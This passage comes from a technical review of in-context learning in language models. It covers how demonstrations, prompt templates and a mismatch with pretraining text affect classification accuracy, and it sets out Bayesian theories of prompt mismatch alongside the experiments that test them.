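Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first without demonstrations and then with them. The demonstrations turn 12 replies outside the label space into correct answers and 2 correct answers into replies outside it, so the label space contributes 10 points to the change in accuracy. Among the replies that were valid both times, 9 become right and 11 become wrong, so discrimination contributes −2 points. Accuracy rises by 8 points, although the demonstrations made the model slightly worse at telling the classes apart.

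Label space and format improved accuracy for every model and dataset, and together they made up a large part of the gain. The contribution from discrimination was unstable. It was negative for at least one model on every dataset, and for all of them on the hate-speech and topic datasets. The demonstrations corrected many wrong answers, but they also made a comparable number of right answers wrong.

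This suggests how accuracy could decline without any new source of harm. The gains from label space and format stop growing once every reply is valid. If the model continues to lose correct answers as the prompt gets longer, its accuracy then falls. The losses could come from an unfamiliar format, distraction or copying the demonstrations' labels, so this account does not favour the mismatch explanation over the others.

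When Long and colleagues added to the zero-shot prompt a sentence listing the allowed answers, it helped every model except Llama 2 about as much as five demonstrations did. The added sentence made every reply from ChatGPT and GPT-3 (a later instruction-tuned version) valid, and adding demonstrations then hardly changed their accuracy. A model that follows instructions well may therefore gain little from demonstrations.

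The decomposition also helps explain the random-label result. When Long and colleagues replaced every correct label with a wrong one, discrimination fell, but the demonstrations made as many replies valid as they had with correct labels. The overall loss was modest because so much of the gain came from validity.

The models told the classes apart considerably better when the demonstrations resembled the test question. They tended to repeat the labels of these similar examples, which were often correct for the test question too. When the similar examples came from the wrong classes, accuracy was lower than with random demonstrations.

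The models also copied the style of the demonstrations without being asked to. When GPT-3 summarised chat conversations, rewriting the five example summaries in formal language lowered its score from 32.3 to 27.6, close to its zero-shot score of 26.4. GPT-3's formal summaries were not necessarily worse, because the score only counts words that overlap with the reference summaries.

### Colons, capitals and line breaks

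Format can also mean the small details of a template, such as whether a colon follows the word "Answer". In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules for generating equivalent templates that differ only in punctuation, spacing, capitals or the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and compared ten randomly chosen templates.

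The median gap between the best and worst template was 7.5 points. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the gap on one task was 76 points. On a task that involves sorting passages into four types of stereotype, removing only the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

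Such results show that format can matter more than the number of demonstrations usually does. It is less clear that they show format *mismatch*, where a template does badly because it is far from the pretraining text. If mismatch were the cause, similar templates should do about equally well, and moving step by step away from a good template should steadily lower accuracy. Sclar and colleagues tested something close to this by making two successive small changes to a template and checking whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, the rate expected by chance.

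Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, asked whether a template that suits one model also suits another. They tested 21 models on four classification tasks. They combined different wordings, such as "input:" or "text:" before the input, with different separators, which gave 168 or 216 possible templates per task. They then took 30 templates at random and compared which ten worked best for each model. Only a few pairs of models shared seven or more of their ten best, while two sets of ten picked at random would share about three.

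The differences in which templates work best within a model family are more telling. Voronov and colleagues point out that models in one family share an architecture and training data, so one would expect them to do best with the same templates. Sclar and colleagues found a similar problem with LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. When one model outperformed the other by at least two points under one template, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points under a different template. If a template's fit to the pretraining text determined its accuracy, models trained on the same text should mostly do best with the same templates. They might still differ in how well they learned rare formats, but then the mismatch explanation has to include the model as well as its training data.

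A model can still learn from demonstrations written in a bad template. Voronov and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B two demonstrations of film-review sentiment and averaged its answer probabilities over five templates. Averaging raised accuracy from 83% to 95% and reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 1. The model could do the task well, but its answer in any one template depended partly on the wording.

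Voronov and colleagues found that adding demonstrations could change which templates ranked highest, which complicates studies of demonstration counts. If a researcher picks the best template for two demonstrations and then uses it to test 50, accuracy may fall because that template no longer suits the prompt, even though it would have risen with another template. Most of the accuracy curves described earlier come from a single template, so this remains a possible explanation for any declines they show.

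### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Changing the content of demonstrations can also cause large losses in accuracy, even if all the labels are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the inputs and updated the labels where necessary. For instance, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence calling a film wonderful, and relabelled it from positive to negative.

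They define a demonstration as correct if its answer follows from the task's rule. Whether it is useful depends on what happens when someone takes it away:

$$\text{utility of demonstration } i = \text{error without } i - \text{error with } i$$

A positive value means the demonstration reduces error. A correct demonstration can have a negative value, and it can help with one set of questions while hurting another.

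The main test used short film-review sentences with two possible labels. Every prompt had 32 demonstrations and repeated the task instruction after each sentence. The researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of the demonstrations with edited ones, but still tested the models on ordinary sentences. As a control, they replaced the inputs with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over 100 random selections.

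| Model | No demonstrations | 32 original | Half edited | Three-quarters edited | All edited | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

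With all its demonstrations edited, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was barely above chance and almost 40 points lower than with no demonstrations. The layout and number of demonstrations were the same as in the prompt that gave 100%, so the format can't explain the difference. The neutral facts lowered accuracy much less, even though they were unrelated to film reviews.

The likely reason is that the edited sentences pair words such as "wonderful" with the label "negative", which is correct for those sentences because of the negation. A model that picks up the pairing but ignores the negation will get ordinary sentences wrong. Qiu and colleagues describe this more generally as a shift in the evidence that the prompt provides, but acknowledge that this description is an abstraction and not a full account of the mechanism.

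They also tried edited sentences that looked less like the originals, and these did less damage when only a small share of the demonstrations was edited. If the harm came simply from mismatch, these sentences should have done more damage, because they fit in less well with the rest of the list. An edited demonstration seems to do more harm when nothing obvious sets it apart from the others.

The problem is much smaller in large recent models. On the sentiment task, Gemma-4-31B lost almost nothing and Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, lost nothing. Losses on the harder tasks were smaller but more widespread. For logic puzzles, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the eight demonstrations and shuffled the premises, without changing the solutions. On the hardest puzzles, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.8% to 51.9%, just below the 53.0% it scored with no demonstrations. Gemma-4-31B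 scored 87.3% with no demonstrations, 85.9% with the original ones and 84.6% with the edited ones, so about half of its 2.7-point loss came from adding the original demonstrations.

In these results the demonstrations differ from the question, which is a separate problem from a prompt that differs from the pretraining text. The two are easy to confuse because both can make correct demonstrations harmful. If someone lengthens a prompt with examples from a less suitable source after the good ones run out, their mismatch with the question may be enough to lower accuracy as they are added. Llama-2-7B's results suggest that such a decline could be sudden. The model lost 5 points when half of the demonstrations were edited, about 15 more at three-quarters, and another 23 when all of them were.

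### Changing the number of demonstrations

Most of these experiments use a fixed number of demonstrations, so they can't show whether the harm from format or content grows as demonstrations are added. A few of the same studies also varied the number.

Min and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off beyond eight demonstrations, with both correct and random labels. They hypothesize that a few examples are enough to show the format, the label space and the kind of input, while more examples mainly help a learner find the link between inputs and answers. This would explain the plateau, since their models made little use of that link. The same hypothesis fits the long rise in accuracy on the banking task with 77 categories.

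This plateau does not support the mismatch explanation. The classification half of the test used MetaICL, which levelled off even though it had been trained on lists of demonstrations.

Sensitivity to the template doesn't seem to fade quickly either. Sclar and colleagues compared 320 templates for LLaMA-2-70B. With one demonstration, the gap between the best and worst template was at least 29 points on a quarter of the tasks. With five, it was at least 31 points. Five demonstrations may be too few for repetition to reduce the sensitivity, and these results don't show what happens at 50.

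Voronov and colleagues found several cases where accuracy dipped with the first few demonstrations. They averaged over ten templates and, when there were demonstrations, over three sets of them, so a single unlucky layout does not explain the dips. The table shows percentage accuracy by number of demonstrations.

| Model and task | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, news articles in four topics | 75 | 51 | 60 |
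| BLOOM-3B, news articles in four topics | 66 | 45 | 46 |
| OPT-30B, film-review sentiment | 79 | 64 | 79 |
| LLaMA-30B, encyclopedia entries in 14 categories | 51 | 43 | 53 |
| Falcon-7B, film-review sentiment | 72 | 77 | 83 |

Early dips in accuracy fit the mismatch explanation, but two demonstrations can show at most two of the four news topics, and a model may then favour those topics. One method that Voronov and colleagues tested corrects for such preferences by measuring the probability the model gives each answer when the input is a meaningless placeholder, then adjusting its predictions. This raised Falcon-7B's two-shot accuracy on news articles from 51% to 73%, close to its uncorrected zero-shot accuracy. Most of that dip therefore seems to come from a bias towards certain answers rather than a failure to understand the articles.

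The study probably understates how often demonstrations hurt accuracy, because Voronov and colleagues dropped four of their original 23 base models, including Llama-2-7B, when two demonstrations did not consistently improve them. They later added two newer instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Both did at least as well with two demonstrations as with none on all four tasks. This is consistent with more prompt-like training having reduced the mismatch, but these models are also better in many other ways.

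Only Long and colleagues found a late decline. They tested 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 demonstrations and averaged accuracy over their nine datasets. ChatGPT, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B peaked at five, while GPT-3 did best at 15. All four models were instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning does not prevent a decline. The researchers reported their decomposition only for five demonstrations. Repeating it at 15 would show whether the three declining models had begun to produce wrong answers more often or had gone back to producing invalid ones.

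## How a mismatch with pretraining data limits what examples teach

Experiments that change the prompt can show that accuracy falls, but not how much harm an unfamiliar format should do or whether the harm should grow with each demonstration. Xie and colleagues worked this out for an idealised model that has learned its pretraining text perfectly. They proved that the model can still learn from a list of unrelated examples if each example carries enough evidence about the task to outweigh the misleading evidence from the transitions between examples.

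### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues assume that every pretraining document has a hidden concept, θ, which governs how the text moves from one thing to the next. Biographies might share one concept and football reports another. The documents aren't labeled with their concepts, so a model has to infer the concept from the words so far to predict the next word well.

Each document is modeled with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a token from each state it visits. In a biography, the hidden states could be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". A reader sees "Albert Einstein", "German" and "physicist" but not the states. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states, such as a 70% chance that an occupation follows a nationality.

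A prompt contains n demonstrations of k tokens each, with k − 1 tokens for the input and one for the answer. (In the answer rule given earlier, k was the number of demonstrations.) A single concept θ*, the prompt concept, governs all of them. Within a demonstration, the tokens follow θ* as they would in a pretraining document. But each demonstration starts afresh, and a delimiter such as a line break separates it from the next. The mismatch therefore occurs only where one demonstration meets the next, as when "German" comes just before "Mahatma Gandhi".

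### Weighing the concepts

The ideal model doesn't choose one concept. It averages the predictions of all of them, giving more weight to those that the prompt makes more probable:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

By Bayes' rule, the weight of a concept is proportional to its prior probability p(θ), which is its share of the pretraining documents, times the probability that it would produce this prompt. We can divide every weight by the probability that θ* would produce the prompt without changing their proportions. This gives

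$$p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\theta)\, e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

The quantity rₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio, or the evidence per demonstration for θ over the right concept, θ*. It is zero for θ* itself. As demonstrations are added, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to that of θ* shrinks exponentially if rₙ(θ) converges to a negative value and grows exponentially if it converges to a positive one.

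Because rₙ is a ratio, a jump that is equally unlikely under every concept doesn't change it. "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" may be very rare, but rarity alone does no harm. A jump does harm when it is more likely under a wrong concept than under the right one. Suppose the pretraining text also includes indexes of famous people, with a line break after every few words. Each line break in the prompt is then evidence for an index and against a biography, even though the biography concept produced every demonstration.

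If the prompt were an ordinary document from θ*, the evidence could not favour a wrong concept on average, because data has, on average, at least as high a log probability under the process that produced it as under any other. So in this theory, only the mismatch can make the evidence favour a wrong concept on average.

### The distinguishability condition

Tokens within a demonstration provide the signal. If the right concept gives the next token a probability of 0.8 and a rival gives it 0.2, that token favours the right concept by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of this log ratio over the tokens that actually occur in such prompts. Xie and colleagues prove that as n grows,

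$$\lim_{n\to\infty} r_n(\theta) \;<\; -\sum_{j=2}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;+\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here KLⱼ is the average evidence from the j-th token of a demonstration, given the tokens before it. The two error terms limit how far the joins can pull the other way:

$$\epsilon_{\text{start}} = \log\frac{1}{c_8}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{delim}} = 2\log\frac{c_2}{c_1} + \log\frac{c_4}{c_3}$$

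The start term covers how each demonstration begins. The constant c₈ is a lower limit on the probability of any starting state under the right concept, so the term is large if some beginnings are very rare in real documents. The delimiter term covers the separators. The probability of moving to a delimiter is at least c₁ under the right concept and at most c₂ under the wrong ones. The probability that a document starts with a delimiter is between c₃ and c₄.

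The right-hand side of the bound is negative when

$$\sum_{j=2}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Xie and colleagues call θ* distinguishable if this holds for every other concept. They show in Theorem 1 that, when θ* is distinguishable, the model's answer converges to the most likely answer under the task itself as n grows without limit. Its error rate approaches the lowest any predictor could achieve, despite the mismatch.

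The strength of the signal from demonstrations depends on which rival concepts are plausible. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris". Both pairs fit "capital" and "largest city", so they don't show which is meant, and a model could continue "USA →" with either Washington or New York. Adding "Australia → Sydney" would rule out "capital". In the paper's test on matching countries with sports, Qwen3-235B answered 60% of questions correctly with eight demonstrations that pointed clearly to one rule, compared with 20% when the demonstrations fitted several rules. When the pairs in a prompt are ambiguous, even a small mismatch with the pretraining data could determine the model's answer.

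Even a model that puts all its probability on the right concept has to infer which hidden state the new input starts from. Xie and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the true distribution of starting states is close to the one the model predicts after a delimiter. The two distributions must differ by less than a quarter of the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. If those answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the distributions must differ by less than 0.05 on any event. A format that breaks this assumption could cause wrong answers even after the model has identified the task.

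### An example with two concepts

The effect of adding demonstrations is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose there are two equally likely concepts, one right and one wrong, and each demonstration provides 0.4 nats of evidence for the right one. The joins favour the wrong concept by a fixed amount per demonstration, which is the mismatch cost. The odds on the right concept after n demonstrations are then

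$$\text{odds} = e^{\,n\,(0.4 - \text{cost})}$$

| Demonstrations | Odds with a cost of 0.1 | Odds with a cost of 0.5 | Probability of the right concept with a cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 11 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 32 | about 14,800 | 0.04 | 4% |

With a mismatch penalty of 0.1, the model assigns almost all of its probability to the right concept by the 32nd demonstration. Raising the penalty to 0.5 shifts almost all of that probability to the wrong concept, even though every demonstration is still correct. Adding more demonstrations then makes the model favor the wrong concept even more.

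The odds affect accuracy by changing the averaged prediction. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the right concept gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 while the wrong concept gives it 0.3. With no demonstrations, the average is 0.6 and the model answers correctly. With a cost of 0.5, the average drops just below 0.5 at the seventh demonstration, and the model starts to answer wrongly. The average falls to 0.32 by the 32nd demonstration.

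Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) state in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* that, as examples accumulate, a Bayesian learner puts all its weight on the task under which those examples have the highest expected probability. This is usually the intended task, but a mismatch between the examples and the pretraining data can make it a different one.

With only two concepts and a constant penalty per demonstration, the odds either always rise or always fall, so this model can't produce a late decline. Zhao and colleagues' conjecture of two opposing effects therefore needs another assumption, such as demonstrations that become less informative or a penalty that grows with prompt length.

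In this theory, a third concept could also produce a late decline, even if each demonstration has the same effect as the last. Suppose that the right concept starts with a probability of 10%, a close rival has 10%, and an unrelated kind of document has the other 80%. After accounting for the mismatch, each demonstration favours the right concept over the unrelated one by 0.5 nats, but favours the close rival over the right concept by 0.05. The first eight demonstrations largely rule out the unrelated concept and raise the right concept's probability to 38%. The rival's advantage keeps growing, however, and by the 32nd demonstration the right concept's probability has fallen to 17%. Nobody has shown that the declines in real models arise this way.

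### When the condition fails

The error terms are upper bounds, which Xie and colleagues derived by replacing the actual effect of each join with the worst effect their assumptions allow. The model must succeed if the signal exceeds this worst case, but it may still succeed otherwise, because the actual effect of the joins may be small enough for the evidence to favour the right concept. Accuracy can therefore decline when the condition fails, but the failure doesn't prove that it will. Proving a decline would require a lower bound that keeps rₙ above zero for some wrong concept.

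Theorem 1 also predicts that if the signal exceeds the error from the mismatch, any early loss of accuracy will disappear with enough demonstrations, because the wrong concepts' weights shrink towards zero. The theorem is therefore consistent with an early dip, but a decline that continued at large n would mean that this condition or another of the theorem's assumptions had failed.

Xie and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers concepts that the model can't rule out. It assumes that small changes in the concept lead to small, smooth changes in the text. Its bound on the error, again for unlimited demonstrations, is

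$$\text{error} \;\le\; \text{lowest possible error} \;+\; g^{-1}\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\gamma\,(\epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}})}{k-1}\right)\right)$$

The error terms take their largest value over the remaining concepts. The factor γ measures how unevenly the predicted text responds to different changes in the concept, and g⁻¹ converts a KL divergence into an error rate.

The demonstrations can fail to rule out a wrong concept only if its total KL divergence from the right one is smaller than the error terms. This total is spread over k − 1 tokens, so with longer demonstrations, any wrong concept that remains must predict each token, including the answer, almost as well as the right concept does. Longer demonstrations therefore reduce the error, but adding more of the same length may not eliminate it, because the bound does not depend on n, the number of demonstrations.

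The KL divergence inside the brackets shrinks roughly as 1/(k − 1), but g⁻¹ behaves like a square root for small values. The guaranteed residual error therefore falls more slowly than the 1/(k − 1) rate Xie and colleagues describe, and quadrupling k − 1 only halves the error. Their Theorem 3 gives a similar bound for questions of varying length, without the smoothness assumption.

### A synthetic language

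Real pretraining text is too messy for its hidden concepts to be identified, so Xie and colleagues built a small artificial language called GINC. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities, such as a person, with one of ten properties, such as a nationality, and a table gives the token for each combination. The entity usually stays the same from one token to the next while the property changes, much as a biography gives different facts about one person. Each of the five concepts has its own probabilities for moving between properties.

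They trained small transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network) on 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. They tested the models on prompts with 0 to 64 demonstrations, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long, using 2,500 prompts for each combination. Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations, as the theory predicts. With 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 16-layer transformer 85% and an LSTM 96%.

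Three ablations tested what this learning depends on:

- **One concept:** when all the pretraining documents came from a single concept, demonstrations brought no improvement. The model had never needed to work out which concept it was reading.
- **Random transitions:** when the pretraining text contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no concepts, in-context learning also failed.
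- **Unseen concepts:** when the prompts came from five new concepts, a normally trained model could not learn them from the demonstrations.

In the random-transition experiment, the training text included the jumps that are rare in ordinary GINC documents, yet the model could not learn from demonstrations. Reducing the mismatch by training on these jumps is therefore not enough if the text has no hidden concept to infer.

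All three ablations used the 4-layer transformer, the weakest model in the study. Arora and colleagues later repeated the main GINC experiment and found that Xie and colleagues had not trained their smaller models long enough, which casts doubt on part of the apparent benefit of model size. The short training matters less for the ablations, because the same small model did learn from demonstrations after normal training.

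The clearest sign of harm came from a version of GINC with 12 concepts, a vocabulary of 100 and much more predictable transitions between states. Accuracy fell below its zero-shot level with the first few demonstrations, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the structure of the prompt is distracting at first. More predictable transitions could well produce this pattern, because they make an unexpected jump more disruptive but also make each demonstration more informative about its concept. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because this version also differed from the main experiments in its number of concepts, and Xie and colleagues did not vary the mismatch by itself. In none of the GINC settings they report does accuracy decline later, as more demonstrations are added.

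GINC also shows how loose the theory's bounds can be. With 100 hidden states, some starting state must have a probability of at most 1%, so the start term is at least log 100, or 4.6 nats. But a GINC prompt starts each demonstration from one of ten states, while documents start from all 100 with nearly equal probability, so the actual starting mismatch is at most about 2.3 nats. The theory's condition, when calculated with these bounds, could easily fail even if the model learns without difficulty.

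Arora and colleagues tested whether GINC models improve at the rate expected of a Bayesian learner. They derived a formula for the probability of the next example and fitted it to the first 5% of each curve. On the rest, its typical error was about 5% of the average probability, compared with 6% for a power law, a common alternative. The fitted prior probabilities were also roughly equal, matching the concepts' equal shares of the pretraining data.

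This supports the Bayesian account but not the part about mismatch. The formula treats every example as identical and ignores the joins between examples, so the performance it predicts can only rise or level off. Its good fit suggests that the joins did little lasting harm in these settings. Explaining a decline would require adding the mismatch back in.

Xie and colleagues also tested the prediction about length on GPT-3, using short passages from LAMBADA, a last-word prediction task. Five short demonstrations gave 69.8% accuracy and five longer ones gave 70.7%, even though the longer ones were less like the test passages. Repeating the five short ones gave 69.6%, so a longer prompt did not help by itself. Ten different short demonstrations gave the highest accuracy, 71.4%. They were about as long in total as the five longer ones but had twice as many joins between examples, so the benefit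 of the extra examples outweighed any harm from the joins. These differences are too small to be strong evidence.

### One unfamiliar format or many

In Xie and colleagues' bound, the mismatch adds a cost for every demonstration. Some kinds of mismatch may have to be paid for only once. Tong and colleagues separate an unfamiliar instruction or template that stays the same throughout the prompt from one that changes with each demonstration. They summarise the result for a constant template as

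$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \beta\, e^{-\alpha N + L d}$$

Here N is the number of demonstrations and α is the evidence that each one adds. The distance between the unfamiliar template and a familiar one is d, and L is how sharply the evidence can change between them. The product Ld does not grow with N, so the total evidence outweighs it once there are enough demonstrations.

When each demonstration uses a different unfamiliar template, each one adds its own penalty. Accuracy then improves only if the evidence from the demonstrations grows faster than the total penalty. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* gives typos as an example, since a user rarely makes the same typo every time.

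The difference comes from an assumption about how prompts are written. Tong and colleagues assume that someone chooses the template once and copies it, so the tenth copy provides no new evidence about the task. If a model had learned this, the delimiter would stop affecting its predictions after a few lines. Xie and colleagues' bound instead includes the delimiter's effect every time it appears. For ordinary prompts, Tong and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for the labels and line breaks, which repeat exactly. The jumps between unrelated inputs do not repeat, so they are more likely to cause harm that accumulates.

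A one-time penalty is a simple explanation for the early dip. In the earlier example with two concepts and a net gain of 0.3 nats per demonstration, if the switch to a list subtracts 1 nat at the start, the odds on the right concept fall from 1 to 0.5 with the first demonstration. They pass 1 again at the fourth and keep rising. Only a penalty that accumulates with more demonstrations could make the evidence favor the wrong concept permanently.

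Tong and colleagues tested the distinction with three-digit addition on Qwen3-235B, using 1 to 50 demonstrations. When every demonstration had a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign but still gave the sum as its answer, the probabilities of the correct digits fluctuated at first and then settled. When the sign varied between multiplication, division and subtraction, the probabilities still fluctuated with many demonstrations. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), reports a similar pattern, in which the model's sensitivity to the signs even increased in the varied case.

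The later experiment used a single addition problem, so it illustrates the effect more than it measures it. The signs were misleading, which is different from being unfamiliar. The theory also has to assume how the model extends its learned probabilities to a template that never appeared with the task in pretraining, because the pretraining text alone doesn't determine this.

### A guarantee for a finite number of demonstrations

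Xie and colleagues' theorems describe what happens with unlimited demonstrations. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves that the number of demonstrations needed grows at most polynomially with the required precision. The result also covers prompts that look unlike pretraining text, and mixtures of many kinds of document, not just hidden Markov models.

Two constants capture the mismatch. The first, a, measures how nearly independent two passages are when a line break separates them, given their concept. If a is 1, they are completely independent and joining unrelated examples causes no distortion. The second, b, is a lower limit on the probability of any token in any context. It prevents an odd join from having a probability of zero, which would make the model's prediction meaningless. For a wrong concept θ, they show that with high probability

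$$\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)} \;<\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{2}\left(\mathrm{KL} - 8\log\frac{1}{ab}\right)\right)$$

once n is large enough. KL is now the total evidence from one demonstration. As in Xie and colleagues' condition, the demonstrations work if this signal exceeds a cost that comes from the mismatch.

The result holds even when the demonstrations have randomly flipped labels. A wrong label can weaken a demonstration's evidence by only a limited amount, and the inputs still help identify the task. Wies and colleagues connect this to Min and colleagues' finding that random labels did little damage to accuracy. They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is mostly task recognition, in which the model uses demonstrations to identify a task it already learned in pretraining.

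The conditions are hard for real models to meet. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, b must be below 1/50,000, because the token probabilities add up to 1. The penalty in the formula is then at least 87 nats per demonstration. A short film review with a one-word label is unlikely to provide that much evidence. Even if a 30-token demonstration provided 100 nats, the guarantee would need about 500 demonstrations to hold with 95% probability. Real models often improve with five or ten, so although the theorem shows that learning is possible under a mismatch, it doesn't predict how many demonstrations it takes.

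The requirement on a is also strict. Wies and colleagues' main theorem requires the best answer to lead every other answer by at least 4(1 − a²) in probability. With a = 0.9, the lead must be at least 0.76, and with a below about 0.87, it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. So the theorem covers prompts unlike pretraining text only if line breaks in the pretraining text itself separate nearly independent passages. Wies and colleagues consider it reasonable that consecutive paragraphs are not highly dependent on each other, but a paragraph about Einstein makes his name far more likely in the next one.

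### An ideal predictor

Xie and colleagues assume that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly. Wies and colleagues allow some error, but they require the model's probabilities to be close to the true ones after every possible string of tokens. Pretraining doesn't guarantee this, because it trains the model to predict only text that occurs in the training data. A model could therefore predict ordinary documents very well and still predict badly after a list of fifty unrelated reviews.

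Both theories assume that the model reasons perfectly and that the joins between examples mislead it about the task. They therefore leave out the simplest version of the mismatch explanation, in which the model's predictions are less reliable on unfamiliar text. The two kinds of failure call for different tests, because a misled model should answer consistently according to some other task, while an unreliable one could make errors that fit no task at all.

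Small models can come close to an ideal predictor when their training includes prompts. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap between a small transformer and the ideal predictor generally shrank with more and longer training prompts. But this training removed the format mismatch, so the result is little evidence that models trained on ordinary documents would come as close.

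Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found departures from ideal Bayesian behaviour in larger models, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4. In one test, they gave models 50 biased coin flips and had them continue the sequence. A Bayesian learner that treats the flips as interchangeable should keep the same average prediction as it continues, because the flips it makes up contain no new information. Most models passed this test over 25 further flips, but their predictions often drifted over 100. The models also departed from the Bayesian benchmark on random numbers and on simple patient records written in words.

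This counts against a model that treats demonstrations as an unordered set of evidence. It is weaker evidence against Xie and colleagues' account, because their ideal predictor treats the prompt as a document, in which order matters. In GINC, reordering the same four demonstrations changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Still, the drift in Falck and colleagues' tests grew with the length of the generated text, as expected if an imperfect predictor's small errors build up.

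*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives an error bound with a separate term for imperfect pretraining. Under certain conditions, the error from not knowing the task shrinks geometrically as demonstrations are added. Demonstrations can't remove the pretraining error, which would explain a plateau in accuracy. To explain a late decline, the pretraining error would have to grow as the prompt gets longer and less like the pretraining data, and neither Xie and colleagues nor Wies and colleagues model that.

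### A task already in the prior

Both theories also assume that the prompt's task is among the concepts in the pretraining data. By Bayes' rule, a concept with a prior probability of zero keeps a weight of zero, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. If the task is missing from the pretraining data, the model can only mix the predictions of concepts from pretraining, and more demonstrations shift more weight to whichever of these fits best. This matches the failure on unseen concepts in GINC.

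Large models seem less restricted by their pretraining data. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a made-up task that paired sports with animals and vegetables with sports, which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly from demonstrations. The post suggests that a concept could combine simpler parts, such as a familiar set of categories and a general operation like swapping labels. Wies and colleagues leave the extension to new tasks open. If models can combine parts this way, the prior covers far more tasks than there are types of document, and the theory can't predict which demonstrations will be useful unless it specifies which combinations a model can form.

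## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

Demonstrations can help a model identify a task it already knows from pretraining, such as judging sentiment, or learn a rule that is new to it. Identifying a task should take only a few demonstrations, but a model that learns rules could keep improving as it is given hundreds. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) called these abilities task recognition and task learning, and measured them separately.

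### Three ways to label a demonstration

In task recognition, the model's answer depends on which inputs and which labels appear in the prompt, but not on which label goes with which input:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The left side conditions on the input-label pairs, while the right side conditions on the inputs and labels as two separate collections. If someone shuffled the labels among the film reviews, a model limited to recognition would give the same answers, because it uses the rule it learned in pretraining. Task learning means picking up the rule from the pairs, so shuffling the labels would prevent the model from learning it.

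Pan and colleagues wrote their prompts in three versions.

| Version | Label for "A warm, funny film" | Label for "The plot dragged" | Ability that can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | positive | negative | Recognition and learning |
| Random | negative | negative | Recognition |
| Abstract | 1 | 0 | Learning |

The random version draws every label at random, as Min and colleagues did. The abstract version uses numbers, letters or symbols as labels, in a bare template that doesn't mention the task. Even these labels have associations from pretraining ("0" tends to be associated with negative), so Pan and colleagues reassigned them at random for every prompt, and "1" could mean positive in one prompt and negative in the next.

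The experiments used 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxic language, topic or stance, and whether one sentence implies or paraphrases another. The models were four sizes of GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), four of LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and six of OPT (350 million to 66 billion). Each prompt had 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations, with a new set for every test question.

With random labels, accuracy was above chance but stayed roughly flat as the models got larger and as the number of demonstrations rose. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled demonstrations.

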